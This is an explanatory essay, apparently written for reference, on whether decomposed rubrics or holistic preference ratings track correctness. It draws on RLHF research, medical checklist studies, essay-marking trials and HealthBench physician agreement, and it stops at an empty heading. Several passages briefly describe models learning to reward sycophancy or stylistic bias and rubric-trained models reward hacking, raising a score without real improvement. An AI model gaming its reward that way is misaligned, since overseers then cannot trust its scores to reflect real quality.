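# Whether Decomposed Rubrics Track Truth Better Than Holistic Preference Ratings

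## What rubrics and preference ratings measure

A rubric is a list of criteria for an answer, usually with weights, that a grader judges one at a time. The practice comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Developers of AI language models now use rubrics both to grade answers and to train models on the grades. The older practice in AI is to ask for a holistic rating, meaning any overall judgment that the grader does not build up from separate criteria. This is usually a pairwise preference, in which the grader picks the better of two answers, and sometimes a single score, such as seven out of ten.

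Rubrics and preference ratings both assign a number to an answer, and how well that number indicates correctness is an empirical question for each method. The evidence needs careful interpretation because the grader may be a person or a language model (an "AI judge"). Many experiments compare a rubric with a single overall score from an AI judge, which does not establish how rubrics compare with human pairwise preferences.

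### How models learn from judgments

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three standard steps for turning that model into an assistant. Developers train the model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. The preferences need not come from people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

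A program can grade some tasks without any judgment, by comparing the final number in a maths problem with the known solution or running code against tests. Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be graded this way. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no fact settles which is better. Medical advice falls between these. It contains claims that are right or wrong, but they appear in free text with many acceptable wordings, so a simple matching program can't pick them out.

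Rubrics are meant to cover that middle ground. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on a reference answer supplied as correct. An AI judge then graded new answers against the criteria, and the grades were used as the reward in training.

### From judgments to scores

Reward models mostly rest on one formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

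P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is modelled as sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73 and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this formula by assuming that the rater perceives each score plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows if the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the collected pairs.

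The score r is whatever quantity best accounts for the raters' choices, and no term in the formula stands for truth. If several things influence the raters, r combines them. Suppose correctness adds 1 to an answer's score and polish adds 1.5. The formula then predicts that raters will choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to such choices learns the raters' stylistic bias (rewarding length, formatting or tone regardless of content), and where raters like to hear their own views confirmed, it also learns to reward sycophancy.

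The scale also has no fixed zero. Zeng and colleagues point out that no unique reward function fits a set of preferences, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so someone has to set one answer's score by hand. A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are wrong.

A rubric score works differently:

rubric score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

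Gunjal and colleagues use this rule with yes/no verdicts. They also try a variant in which the AI judge reads the whole rubric, decides how to weigh the criteria, and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. The rule that turns verdicts into a score, called the aggregation rule, is a separate choice from the criteria themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with negative criteria, where an answer earns credit for avoiding a fault, and calls the resulting score a proxy objective. A model in training can learn to raise such a score without improving what it is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

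### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how closely graders, or repeated gradings, agree. Validity is how well the grade reflects what it is meant to measure, which here is correctness. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference in terms of error. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree, which lowers reliability. Systematic error shifts them all in the same direction, which lowers validity and can't be detected by checking whether they agree.

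Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether AI judges can ignore cosmetic edits and still notice substantive ones. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format. Others changed the substance, for instance by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all of them, and human annotators confirmed the direction of each substantive change. When set to be steady under cosmetic edits, the judges correctly kept their verdict in 94.5% of those cases, but they changed it in only 31.9% of the cases where the substance had changed. Each judge answered one narrow question, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with preference ratings. It does bear on a common argument for rubrics, which is that written criteria often get graders to agree.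 This evidence suggests that such agreement doesn't guarantee graders will notice when a claim has become false.

### The case for splitting the question

To judge whether an answer is good overall, a grader must find the relevant facts, check them, weigh them against omissions and tone, and give one verdict. A rubric item can be as narrow as "Does it give the dose in the reference answer?", which someone with no medical training can answer. Narrow questions also guard against the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences the ratings of unrelated qualities. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had AI judges assess one criterion at a time, although their main findings stayed the same when the judges read whole rubrics at once.

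Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a pairwise preference combines every consideration into a single comparison and doesn't record which parts of an answer were wrong. A rubric does record this, and comparing two rubric scores still yields a preference. Rubrics also allow partial credit, which is useful for training. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that a pass/fail check sorts answers into two groups, while several criteria allow many more gradations. Early in training, when nearly every answer is poor, these gradations help the learner distinguish bad answers from slightly better ones.

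The remaining argument is statistical: errors on separate criteria should partly cancel. Take M equally weighted criteria. On each one the grader gives the score the answer deserves plus an error. The errors average zero over many gradings, each has variance s² (its average squared size), and any two have correlation c. The error in the final score is the mean of these M errors. Squaring that mean gives M terms that average s², one for each criterion, and M(M − 1) cross terms that average cs², one for each ordered pair of different criteria, all divided by M²:

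variance of the mean = (M s² + M(M − 1) c s²) / M² = s² (1 + (M − 1)c) / M.

With ten criteria and independent errors (c = 0), the variance falls to 0.10s², a tenth of the variance with one criterion. With c = 0.3, it falls only to 0.37s². A hundred criteria would reduce that to 0.31s², but adding more could never bring it below 0.30s², because the variance approaches cs² as M grows. Unequal weights also make averaging slightly less effective. Bhattarai and colleagues show that, for independent errors, the effective number of criteria is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it falls when one criterion is weighted much more heavily than the rest.

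*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI judges that scored essays on separate traits, gives a rough estimate of c. It reports that the part of the trait scores a statistical model left unexplained correlated at about 0.26 on average, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49. With ten criteria, the formula gives 0.24s² to 0.54s² for that range. These estimates are uncertain, because the correlations for the same human raters in that audit were between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another.

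Adding graders runs into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the equivalent formula to nine AI judges labelling how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

An error common to all the criteria never shrinks. If an answer sounds authoritative and the grader marks every criterion a little too high as a result, the average is too high by exactly that amount. Bhattarai and colleagues concede this in presenting the averaging argument, and write that systematic or correlated errors "do not average away". Shared errors also turn up between graders. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the same criteria to three AI judges and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted verdicts and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the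 AI judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, against the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. (All of these graders used rubrics, so the figure leaves open whether holistic ratings share their errors more or less.)

The averaging argument is incomplete because it compares ten criteria with one criterion rather than with one holistic rating. If a grader's overall judgment is steadier than a typical verdict on a single criterion, the advantage of using ten criteria is smaller than the formula suggests. Researchers can also average holistic ratings by asking more people.

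### A right dose and a wrong one

Imagine a patient asking how much of a medicine to take, and a rubric with one criterion for correctness and three for coverage.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 3 | met | not met |
| Lists common side effects | 2 | met | met |
| Warns about other medicines | 2 | not met | met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | not met | met |
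| Score | 9 in all | 5/9 | 6/9 |

The answer with the wrong dose wins because the rubric gives the dose too little weight. Every verdict in the table is accurate, so a more reliable grader would not change the result. Answer A would win if the dose had a weight above 4. A weight above 6 would ensure that a correct dose alone always beats a wrong dose with full coverage.

Sensible-looking weights don't remove the problem. Gunjal and colleagues say that factual correctness must outweigh style, and give 1.0 to criteria labelled essential, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones. If the dose is labelled essential and the coverage optional, Answer A wins by 0.68 to 0.47, but relabelling the coverage as important, which a careful doctor might well do, makes Answer B win by 0.68 to 0.55. People do misplace weight when they write rubrics. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding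 and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in human-written rubrics with a panel's view of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics it could score, the weights ran against the panel's ranking.

Another solution is to change the aggregation rule. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a plain weighted sum assumes criteria contribute independently and linearly. That assumption is false here, because good advice about side effects does not make up for a dangerous dose. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to answer faithfully about images, instead uses a veto, so that a confirmed serious error cancels the credit earned on other criteria. If the wrong dose counts as such an error, Answer B drops to zero. However, the whole score then depends on one verdict, and averaging no longer protects it from a grader's mistake.

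### Agreement with the author

The main objection to rubrics is that a rubric score measures how far an answer agrees with the person or model that chose the criteria and weights, and measures correctness only to the extent that those choices were right.

A rubric that Lambert reprints shows how easily a rubric can fail to test for truth. It grades responses to a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. The ten criteria cover qualities such as the number of artifacts, their different cultures, the sense of intrigue and the engaging language. Only one criterion, about clear organisation, mentions accuracy, and none requires the artifacts to exist.

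In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric's scores predicted verified purchases. An AI judge scored 60 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service on seven criteria. Drawing out the customer's needs correlated with a sale at 0.368, while remembering earlier parts of the conversation, which sounds just as sensible, correlated at 0.018. The equally weighted total correlated at 0.272, lower than its best component. They argue that any grader using the same rubric, human or AI, would face the same problem. The sample is small and the study had no holistic rating for comparison, but the point that uninformative criteria can weaken a rubric's total doesn't depend on the exact figures.

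*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria has zero correlation with some true objective. The proof is a reason not to use one list for every task. It is a weaker objection to rubrics in general, because rubric authors can write a new list for each question.

The objection also applies to preference scores, which measure agreement with raters whose criteria nobody wrote down. A rubric at least lets others see and dispute its author's decisions, and sometimes the author has good grounds for them. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a rubric whose only criterion is "matches the known answer" is an automatic check of correctness. The objection has no force in that case, but it becomes stronger as the criteria get harder to settle with a reference answer and as the author knows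 less about the subject.

### What can stand in for truth

A fair test needs a measure of correctness that comes from neither the rubric nor the raters. One option is to use pairs of answers where researchers already know which is better. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved, altered them with controlled edits, and checked how often AI judges scored the approved version higher. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubric grading with pairwise preferences on outputs of known higher and lower quality. However, the flaws researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models produce by themselves.

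Multiple-choice questions give an even cleaner test. Researchers can test a rubric-trained model on an exam such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, so no judge's taste affects the marking. But only the final choice is marked, and a model can reach the right one by bad reasoning. For long answers, researchers can break the text into separate claims and check each against sources, which catches false statements but not omissions. Later outcomes, such as the purchases in the matchmaking study, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, but a purchase doesn't show that the answer was true. A benchmark marked by rubric is weaker evidence for rubrics than any of these, since a gain may only mean that the model has learned to satisfy rubrics.

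Agreement with human preferences, though a popular measure, cannot show whether preferences follow the truth, because it treats them as the correct answers. Chehbouni and colleagues add that a correlation with human judgments is only as good as the judgments, which researchers have often collected with vague or inconsistent instructions. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, with no access to whether either was right, and tested them on five public sets of labels. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, the predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes.

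## Checklists and overall judgments in medical and school examinations

Medical and school examiners were comparing itemised grading with overall judgments long before anyone used either to grade AI answers. All the graders in their studies are people, and some of the studies also measure competence independently of both kinds of grade.

Much of the medical evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed in the early 1970s. Candidates rotate through timed stations and carry out a clinical task at each, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner marks them on a checklist of things to ask or do, on an overall scale, or on both. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rwandan medical school's final examination, which had 15 stations of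 12 minutes each. At every station an examiner filled in a checklist worth 20 marks and then rated the whole performance as fail, borderline or pass.

That single verdict is a holistic rating in the strict sense, but many of the overall scales in medicine are not. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies that used both checklists and overall scales on simulated procedures. The overall scales had an average of six items and the checklists an average of 19. Examiners use a checklist to record whether the candidate did something, and an overall scale to judge, on several levels, how well the candidate did. Much of this literature therefore compares a long rubric of narrow yes/no criteria with a short rubric of broad ones, and only some compares a rubric with one undivided judgment.

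### Experienced doctors and the checklist

Critics of checklists most often cite a small study, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). In it, 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family-medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with simulated patients. The family physicians did better than both other groups on the overall score, which combined five 5-point scales, but worse than both on the checklist.

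The usual explanation is that experts need fewer questions. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, argues that they reach decisions about diagnosis and treatment in fewer steps and so leave items unticked. A doctor who has seen an illness many times can recognise it from a few telling details, while a novice works through the whole routine. On a 20-item checklist, a doctor who identifies the illness after nine listed questions would score 45%, while a student who asks sixteen and never identifies it would score 80%.

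Chumley also gives the example of two students who both ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, and the other asks every patient the same questions. They earn the same ticks on the checklist, though a physician watching them could tell that only the first is reasoning. This happens partly because experts differ widely in what they would ask a given patient, so the checklist ends up with the items they all accept, such as when the symptoms started. A student needs little medical knowledge to ask that. Chumley thinks checklists suit tasks with one best sequence of steps, like starting an intravenous line or preparing an aeroplane for take-off.

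The evidence that experts ask fewer questions is thin. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, videotaped three groups of the same sizes in two 15-minute interviews and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the physicians said, but the differences between the groups were not robust. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly. About a third of all utterances were of less frequent kinds, such as empathic comments, giving information and summing up, which earn no credit on a checklist that counts only questions. This may explain the physicians' low scores as much as quick diagnosis does.

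### Surgeons, students and a review of 45 studies

Surgery is a better test because an operation leaves a result that someone else can inspect. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, at eight 15-minute stations where they operated on bench models. At each station, one qualified surgeon completed a checklist for the task and then an overall scale, while a second completed only the overall scale.

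The reported reliability is consistency across stations, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is high when candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others. Alpha was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the overall scale completed after a checklist, and 0.85 for the overall scale alone.

They then used the scores to predict each resident's level of training. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance, and adding the same examiner's overall scores raised this to 71%. The pattern was very similar when they predicted independent evaluations of the finished operations. This second result is more informative because a senior resident can still suture poorly. Filling in the checklist first made the overall scale neither more reliable nor more valid, so these surgeons, at least, could make sound overall judgments without one.

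A direct comparison of checklists with single overall ratings found no advantage for either. In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) had examiners mark 39 medical students with detailed checklists and another 57 with one overall rating per station, using the same eight stations. The two methods were equally reliable, both between examiners and between stations, and their scores correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test. Such a test is a closer measure of correctness than seniority is, though it measures students' knowledge rather than their performance with patients.

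The review by Ilgen and colleagues suggests that the gap between checklists and overall scales is usually small. Agreement between examiners averaged 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall scales. Overall scales were more consistent from station to station (0.80 against 0.69), perhaps partly because nearly all the examinations with several stations used the same overall scale throughout but a different checklist for each task. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76. In most studies they separated junior from senior trainees about equally well, and where one did better, it was usually the overall scale. However, in 39 of the 45 studies the same examiner filled in both forms, so each score may have influenced the other.

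The Rwandan study has this weakness too, although the software hid the checklist totals from the examiners. Across 36 students, the two scores correlated at 0.924. Examiners gave six fails on the overall scale, at four different stations, but no student fell below the checklist pass mark of 64.4% at any station. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the overall scale discriminates better. But the examiners may have been too harsh in those six cases, and this can't be ruled out because nobody independently checked whether the students were competent. Scores averaged 94.3% on the overall scale and 84.3% on the checklist. That gap depends partly on how the overall scale was scored, with any pass counted as 100% and a borderline verdict as 60%.

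### What an overall scale picks up

By the 2010s many medical educators assumed that overall scales capture growing expertise and checklists don't. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, call this "a doctrine" and object that it rests mainly on the 1999 study, which had two psychiatry stations. They cite Hodges and McIlroy (2003), among others, for the related view that overall scales are better at assessing higher-order skills such as clinical reasoning. Wood and Pugh analyzed three years of a nine-station examination for internal-medicine residents in Ottawa, 27 stations in all, to see whether scores rose with each year of training. The checklist and overall scores rose equally at 13 stations. The overall score rose while the checklist score did not at only one station.

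The Ottawa researchers offer several reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. Checklists have changed, and checklist authors now tend to list the key features of a case instead of every step a candidate could take. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe the same shift and add that items can now carry different weights. The Ottawa stations were also harder, since they were set for a fourth-year resident and the 1999 stations for a clerk. These differences suggest that the checklist that penalised the physicians suited its purpose poorly, and that a better author could have avoided much of the penalty. The Ottawa evidence is not decisive, though, because one examiner completed both forms there too.

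Most of this research uses years of training as a proxy for competence, but only a rough one. Scores did not rise with training on either scale at any of the three communication stations in Ottawa, and an earlier study also found no improvement in residents' communication skills over time. Overall scores might also rise with seniority for reasons unrelated to medical skill, such as senior doctors seeming more at ease.

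A University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, gives some grounds for that worry. It used a licensing examination with 1,587 candidates and 190 physician examiners. In two cases, depression and delirium, one physician completed a checklist and another completed an overall scale. The overall scales had higher internal consistency, with alphas of 0.87 and 0.79 in the first of two studies, against 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists. But both physicians also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient, and the strongest correlations in the data were between these ratings and the overall scores. The thesis concludes that the overall scales may not measure the intended part of clinical expertise. If a good bedside manner raised the marks for clinical skill, which is known as the halo effect, the scores would be more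 consistent but less valid.

Overall scales also depend on who fills them in. Regehr and colleagues recommend them only when experts do the scoring, and their examiners were qualified surgeons. Ilgen and colleagues think checklists may need less examiner training, although they say the question needs more study.

A checklist doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) estimated that a reliable assessment of emergency skills would need 5 to 13 examiners with checklists, but only four with an overall scale. Agreement between examiners in the study was 0.30 on whether an action was correct and 0.39 on whether it was timely. But *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, found that the checklist was more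 reliable than the overall scale, though both could distinguish levels of expertise. The paper suggests that the checklist may have done so well because it used a five-point scale, whereas most checklists use yes/no items.

### Choosing the better of two scripts

Studies of school examinations compare pairwise preferences with marking by rubric, which the medical studies do not. In comparative judgment, teachers or examiners see two scripts at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, often the same Bradley-Terry model that underlies reward models, then converts many of these choices into a score for each script. The mark schemes in these studies describe levels of performance on one or two broad qualities instead of listing items to check, so the comparison is between pairwise preferences and a very short rubric. Both methods are meant to measure the quality of an essay, which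 has no answer key.

Comparative judgment has a reputation for high reliability. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, give values from 0.73 to 0.99 across 16 exercises. These figures describe a score pooled from many judgments, whereas the usual figure for marking is the correlation between two individual markers. If two markers' marks correlate at r, the average mark of n such markers has a reliability of

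n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

With r = 0.5, nine markers together reach 0.9, though none of them has become any better at marking.

Some exercises inflate the reliability figure further by choosing pairs adaptively, based on earlier judgments. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) got very high reliability this way for geography essays, but the scores correlated with ordinary marks at only 0.63. On a set of 150 English essays, adaptive pairing produced a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72, but the scores from random pairing agreed better with the pupils' results in other assessments.

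*Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin), a report by England's examinations regulator, compared the methods on 60 answers to each of three history questions. Teams of 12 to 15 examiners made the comparisons, with 23 to 27 judgments per answer and a reliability of 0.87 or 0.88. Marks from individual markers using the mark scheme correlated with one another at about 0.53. By the formula above, the average of six such marks would also have a reliability of 0.87, so the raw figures are not evidence that either method is better.

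They used the candidates' marks on a second history paper as an outside measure. Averaged over the three questions, comparative judgment and marking each correlated with those marks at between 0.56 and 0.58. On one question, about four judgments per answer predicted the second-paper marks as well as one marker did, and five did as well as two markers. They estimated that five judgments took 12.5 minutes per answer, compared with up to 30 for double marking. The examiners' preferences were trained, since they had spent a day learning a shared account of what makes a good history answer.

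Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked whether seeing two essays side by side has any benefit. For 150 English essays, they had real comparisons, about 13 per essay, and separate marks from 17 markers. They rebuilt each comparison from the marks, recording as the winner whichever essay a particular marker had marked higher. Scores from these artificial comparisons correlated with the pupils' coursework marks at 0.562, and scores from the real ones at 0.572. The correlation was 0.482 for a single marker, 0.556 for two markers, and 0.660 for the average of all 17. The advantage of comparative judgment over a single marker thus seems to come from pooling many judgments and adjusting for differences between judges.

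They also checked for a stylistic bias. Very short essays got low scores under both methods, but the judges making comparisons were no more likely than the principal examiner to favour long ones. However, those judges were experienced markers of the same exam paper and may have had its mark scheme in mind.

If pooling is what matters, a simpler rubric with more markers should work as well. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this on English essays by 16-year-olds. Under the usual mark scheme, one marker chooses one level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, then settles on an exact mark within each. Their "levels-only" version drops the exact mark, which cuts the time per essay from about nine minutes to three. The outside measure was each pupil's mark on a similar essay in a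 different exam paper.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Reliability | Correlation with second essay | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mark scheme | 1 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 | 149 |
| Levels only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Levels only | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Levels only | 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 261 |
| Comparative judgment | 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 122 |
| Comparative judgment | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
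| Comparative judgment | about 19 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |

Three markers with the simplified rubric came close to the full comparative judgment exercise in little more than a quarter of the time. Both methods predicted the second essay significantly better than one marker with the usual scheme. They did not differ significantly from each other, and small gaps are hard to interpret because each method had its own set of 150 essays. The reliabilities are also on different scales, so the correlations are the safer comparison. The original grading of the second essay, by a single marker with the usual mark scheme, does not seem to have favoured rubrics. When the researchers had that essay scored by comparative judgment in a follow-up, comparative judgment predicted it no better than before.

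## How far graders agree when they share a rubric

The examiners in those studies graded people, but doctors now grade AI systems too. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, provides a large public record of how often doctors agree. A model answers the last message in a conversation, and a grader checks the answer against criteria that doctors wrote. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

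Most criteria belong to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as one about emergency referrals, recur across many. OpenAI had doctors grade AI answers against these 34 to find out how consistently people apply them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two doctors, so a split usually means one against one. Because every doctor used the criteria, the data can't show whether they would have agreed more on a preference or an overall score.

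### Where doctors split

Borgohain and Mariathas first measured how much the verdicts depend on the doctor and on the criterion. The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance, which means that few doctors were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of split verdicts by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance, because answers meet some criteria much more often than others. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

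That 81.8% includes disagreement and real differences between answers that both doctors noticed, because the statistical model had no term for the case itself. The paper doesn't separate the two, but its published totals allow a rough estimate. Two doctors grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for individual strictness leaves roughly 59 of the 81.8 points as disagreement, and the other 23 are differences between answers.

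Very little predicts which cases doctors will disagree on. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Three AI models classified about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning they require a judgment about what an answer ought to do. Criteria with more normative wording had more disagreement, but a model that included both wording and length explained only 1.2% of the variation. A classifier that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of doctors grading within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they inferred each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor received.

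Doctors disagreed most on borderline answers. They split on 1.9% of cases where almost every doctor had given a pass, compared with 38.5% where the pass rate was below one half. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because quality is measured from the same verdicts and a pass rate near 50% leaves more room for a split. A smaller effect remained when the case in question was left out of the quality measure. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies with a similar pattern, in which agreement among pathologists was 75.3% overall but 48% for borderline abnormalities.

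Missing information was the clearest predictor of a split. In a separate exercise, doctors had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). Where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they split on 13.4% (odds ratio 1.01).

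The explanation may be that doctors can agree that an answer should admit a real gap in medical knowledge, but when the patient has left something out, each doctor has to guess the missing detail or decide whether the model should have asked. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because conversations with missing context may also be graded on different criteria, and doctors disagree most often (30.0%) on the group of criteria about seeking context. The uncertainty labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation.

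Some of the rest may come from individual doctors grading inconsistently. No HealthBench doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody can estimate how much. In another biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread slides with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement of 78% sounds high, but doctors who ticked boxes at random would also agree fairly often, because most verdicts are positive. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

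κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In HealthBench, 77% of verdicts are "met". Two graders who gave "met" 77% of the time without reading anything would both say "met" in 0.77² = 59.3% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.23² = 5.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 64.6%, and

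κ = (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38.

This is a rough estimate that Borgohain and Mariathas do not report. It pools all the doctors and criteria, which somewhat overstates how much the doctors agree, since two graders will often agree merely because most answers meet a criterion. Removing the 15.8% of variance due to the criteria leaves a kappa of about 0.27 for a typical single criterion.

Kappa falls when one verdict dominates, even if raw agreement stays the same. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, ten physicians judged whether answers from five AI models were correct, giving one holistic verdict per answer. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. Raw agreement and kappa were furthest apart for the two weakest models, for which physicians marked only 13.6% and 16.6%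 of answers correct.

These doctors agreed more on whole answers than the HealthBench doctors did on single criteria, which is a reason not to assume that smaller questions always produce more agreement. It doesn't show that holistic verdicts are more reliable, because the questions, answers and doctors all differed, and it may be easier to agree on whether a clinical answer is correct than on whether a chatbot hedged appropriately.

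### Agreement on preferences

No published experiment seems to measure how much experts agree on the same AI answers with both a rubric and pairwise preferences. *JudgmentBench* comes closest. Its 51 lawyers worked on 30 legal tasks, using a rubric for some and choosing between two outputs for others. But each output had 50 versions, to avoid relying on any single one, so two lawyers seldom graded the same thing. They overlapped 206 times with the rubric, where their scores had a reliability of 0.442, but only three times with preferences.

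A model had written each output to an excellent, good or intermediate standard, so the researchers could still check whether lawyers favoured the same level of quality. Two lawyers favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An individual lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Both figures probably understate how often lawyers would agree on the same pair of outputs, because they were generally reading different versions.

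In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts choose between two AI-written research reports for each of 5,651 questions. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.428. Their raw agreement was lower than the HealthBench doctors', but their kappa was slightly higher because chance agreement between two options that win equally often is only 50%. Lv and colleagues had made the task harder by removing obviously weak reports, including those with evident factual errors, so the results are weak evidence about whether experts agree on what is true.

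One matched comparison exists, between two kinds of holistic rating. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged 612 pairs of images both by choosing between them and by scoring each image separately. Kappa was 0.373 for the direct choices and 0.306 for the scores after the researchers converted them into choices. People may agree a little more when they compare images than when they score them, but the study used no rubric, and aesthetic judgments are a distant analogy for judgments of correctness.

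| Material | Judgment | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench answers | One criterion, met or not | 78% | about 0.38 |
| German clinical answers | Whole answer, correct or not | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Legal work | Total rubric score | not reported | 0.44 |
| Research reports | Pairwise preference | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Images | Pairwise preference | not reported | 0.37 |
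| Images | Single scores, converted to preferences | not reported | 0.31 |

The last column mixes several statistics, and the material varies at least as much as the method. Nothing in the table suggests that experts using a rubric agree with each other much more than experts stating a preference do.

### AI judges with a common rubric

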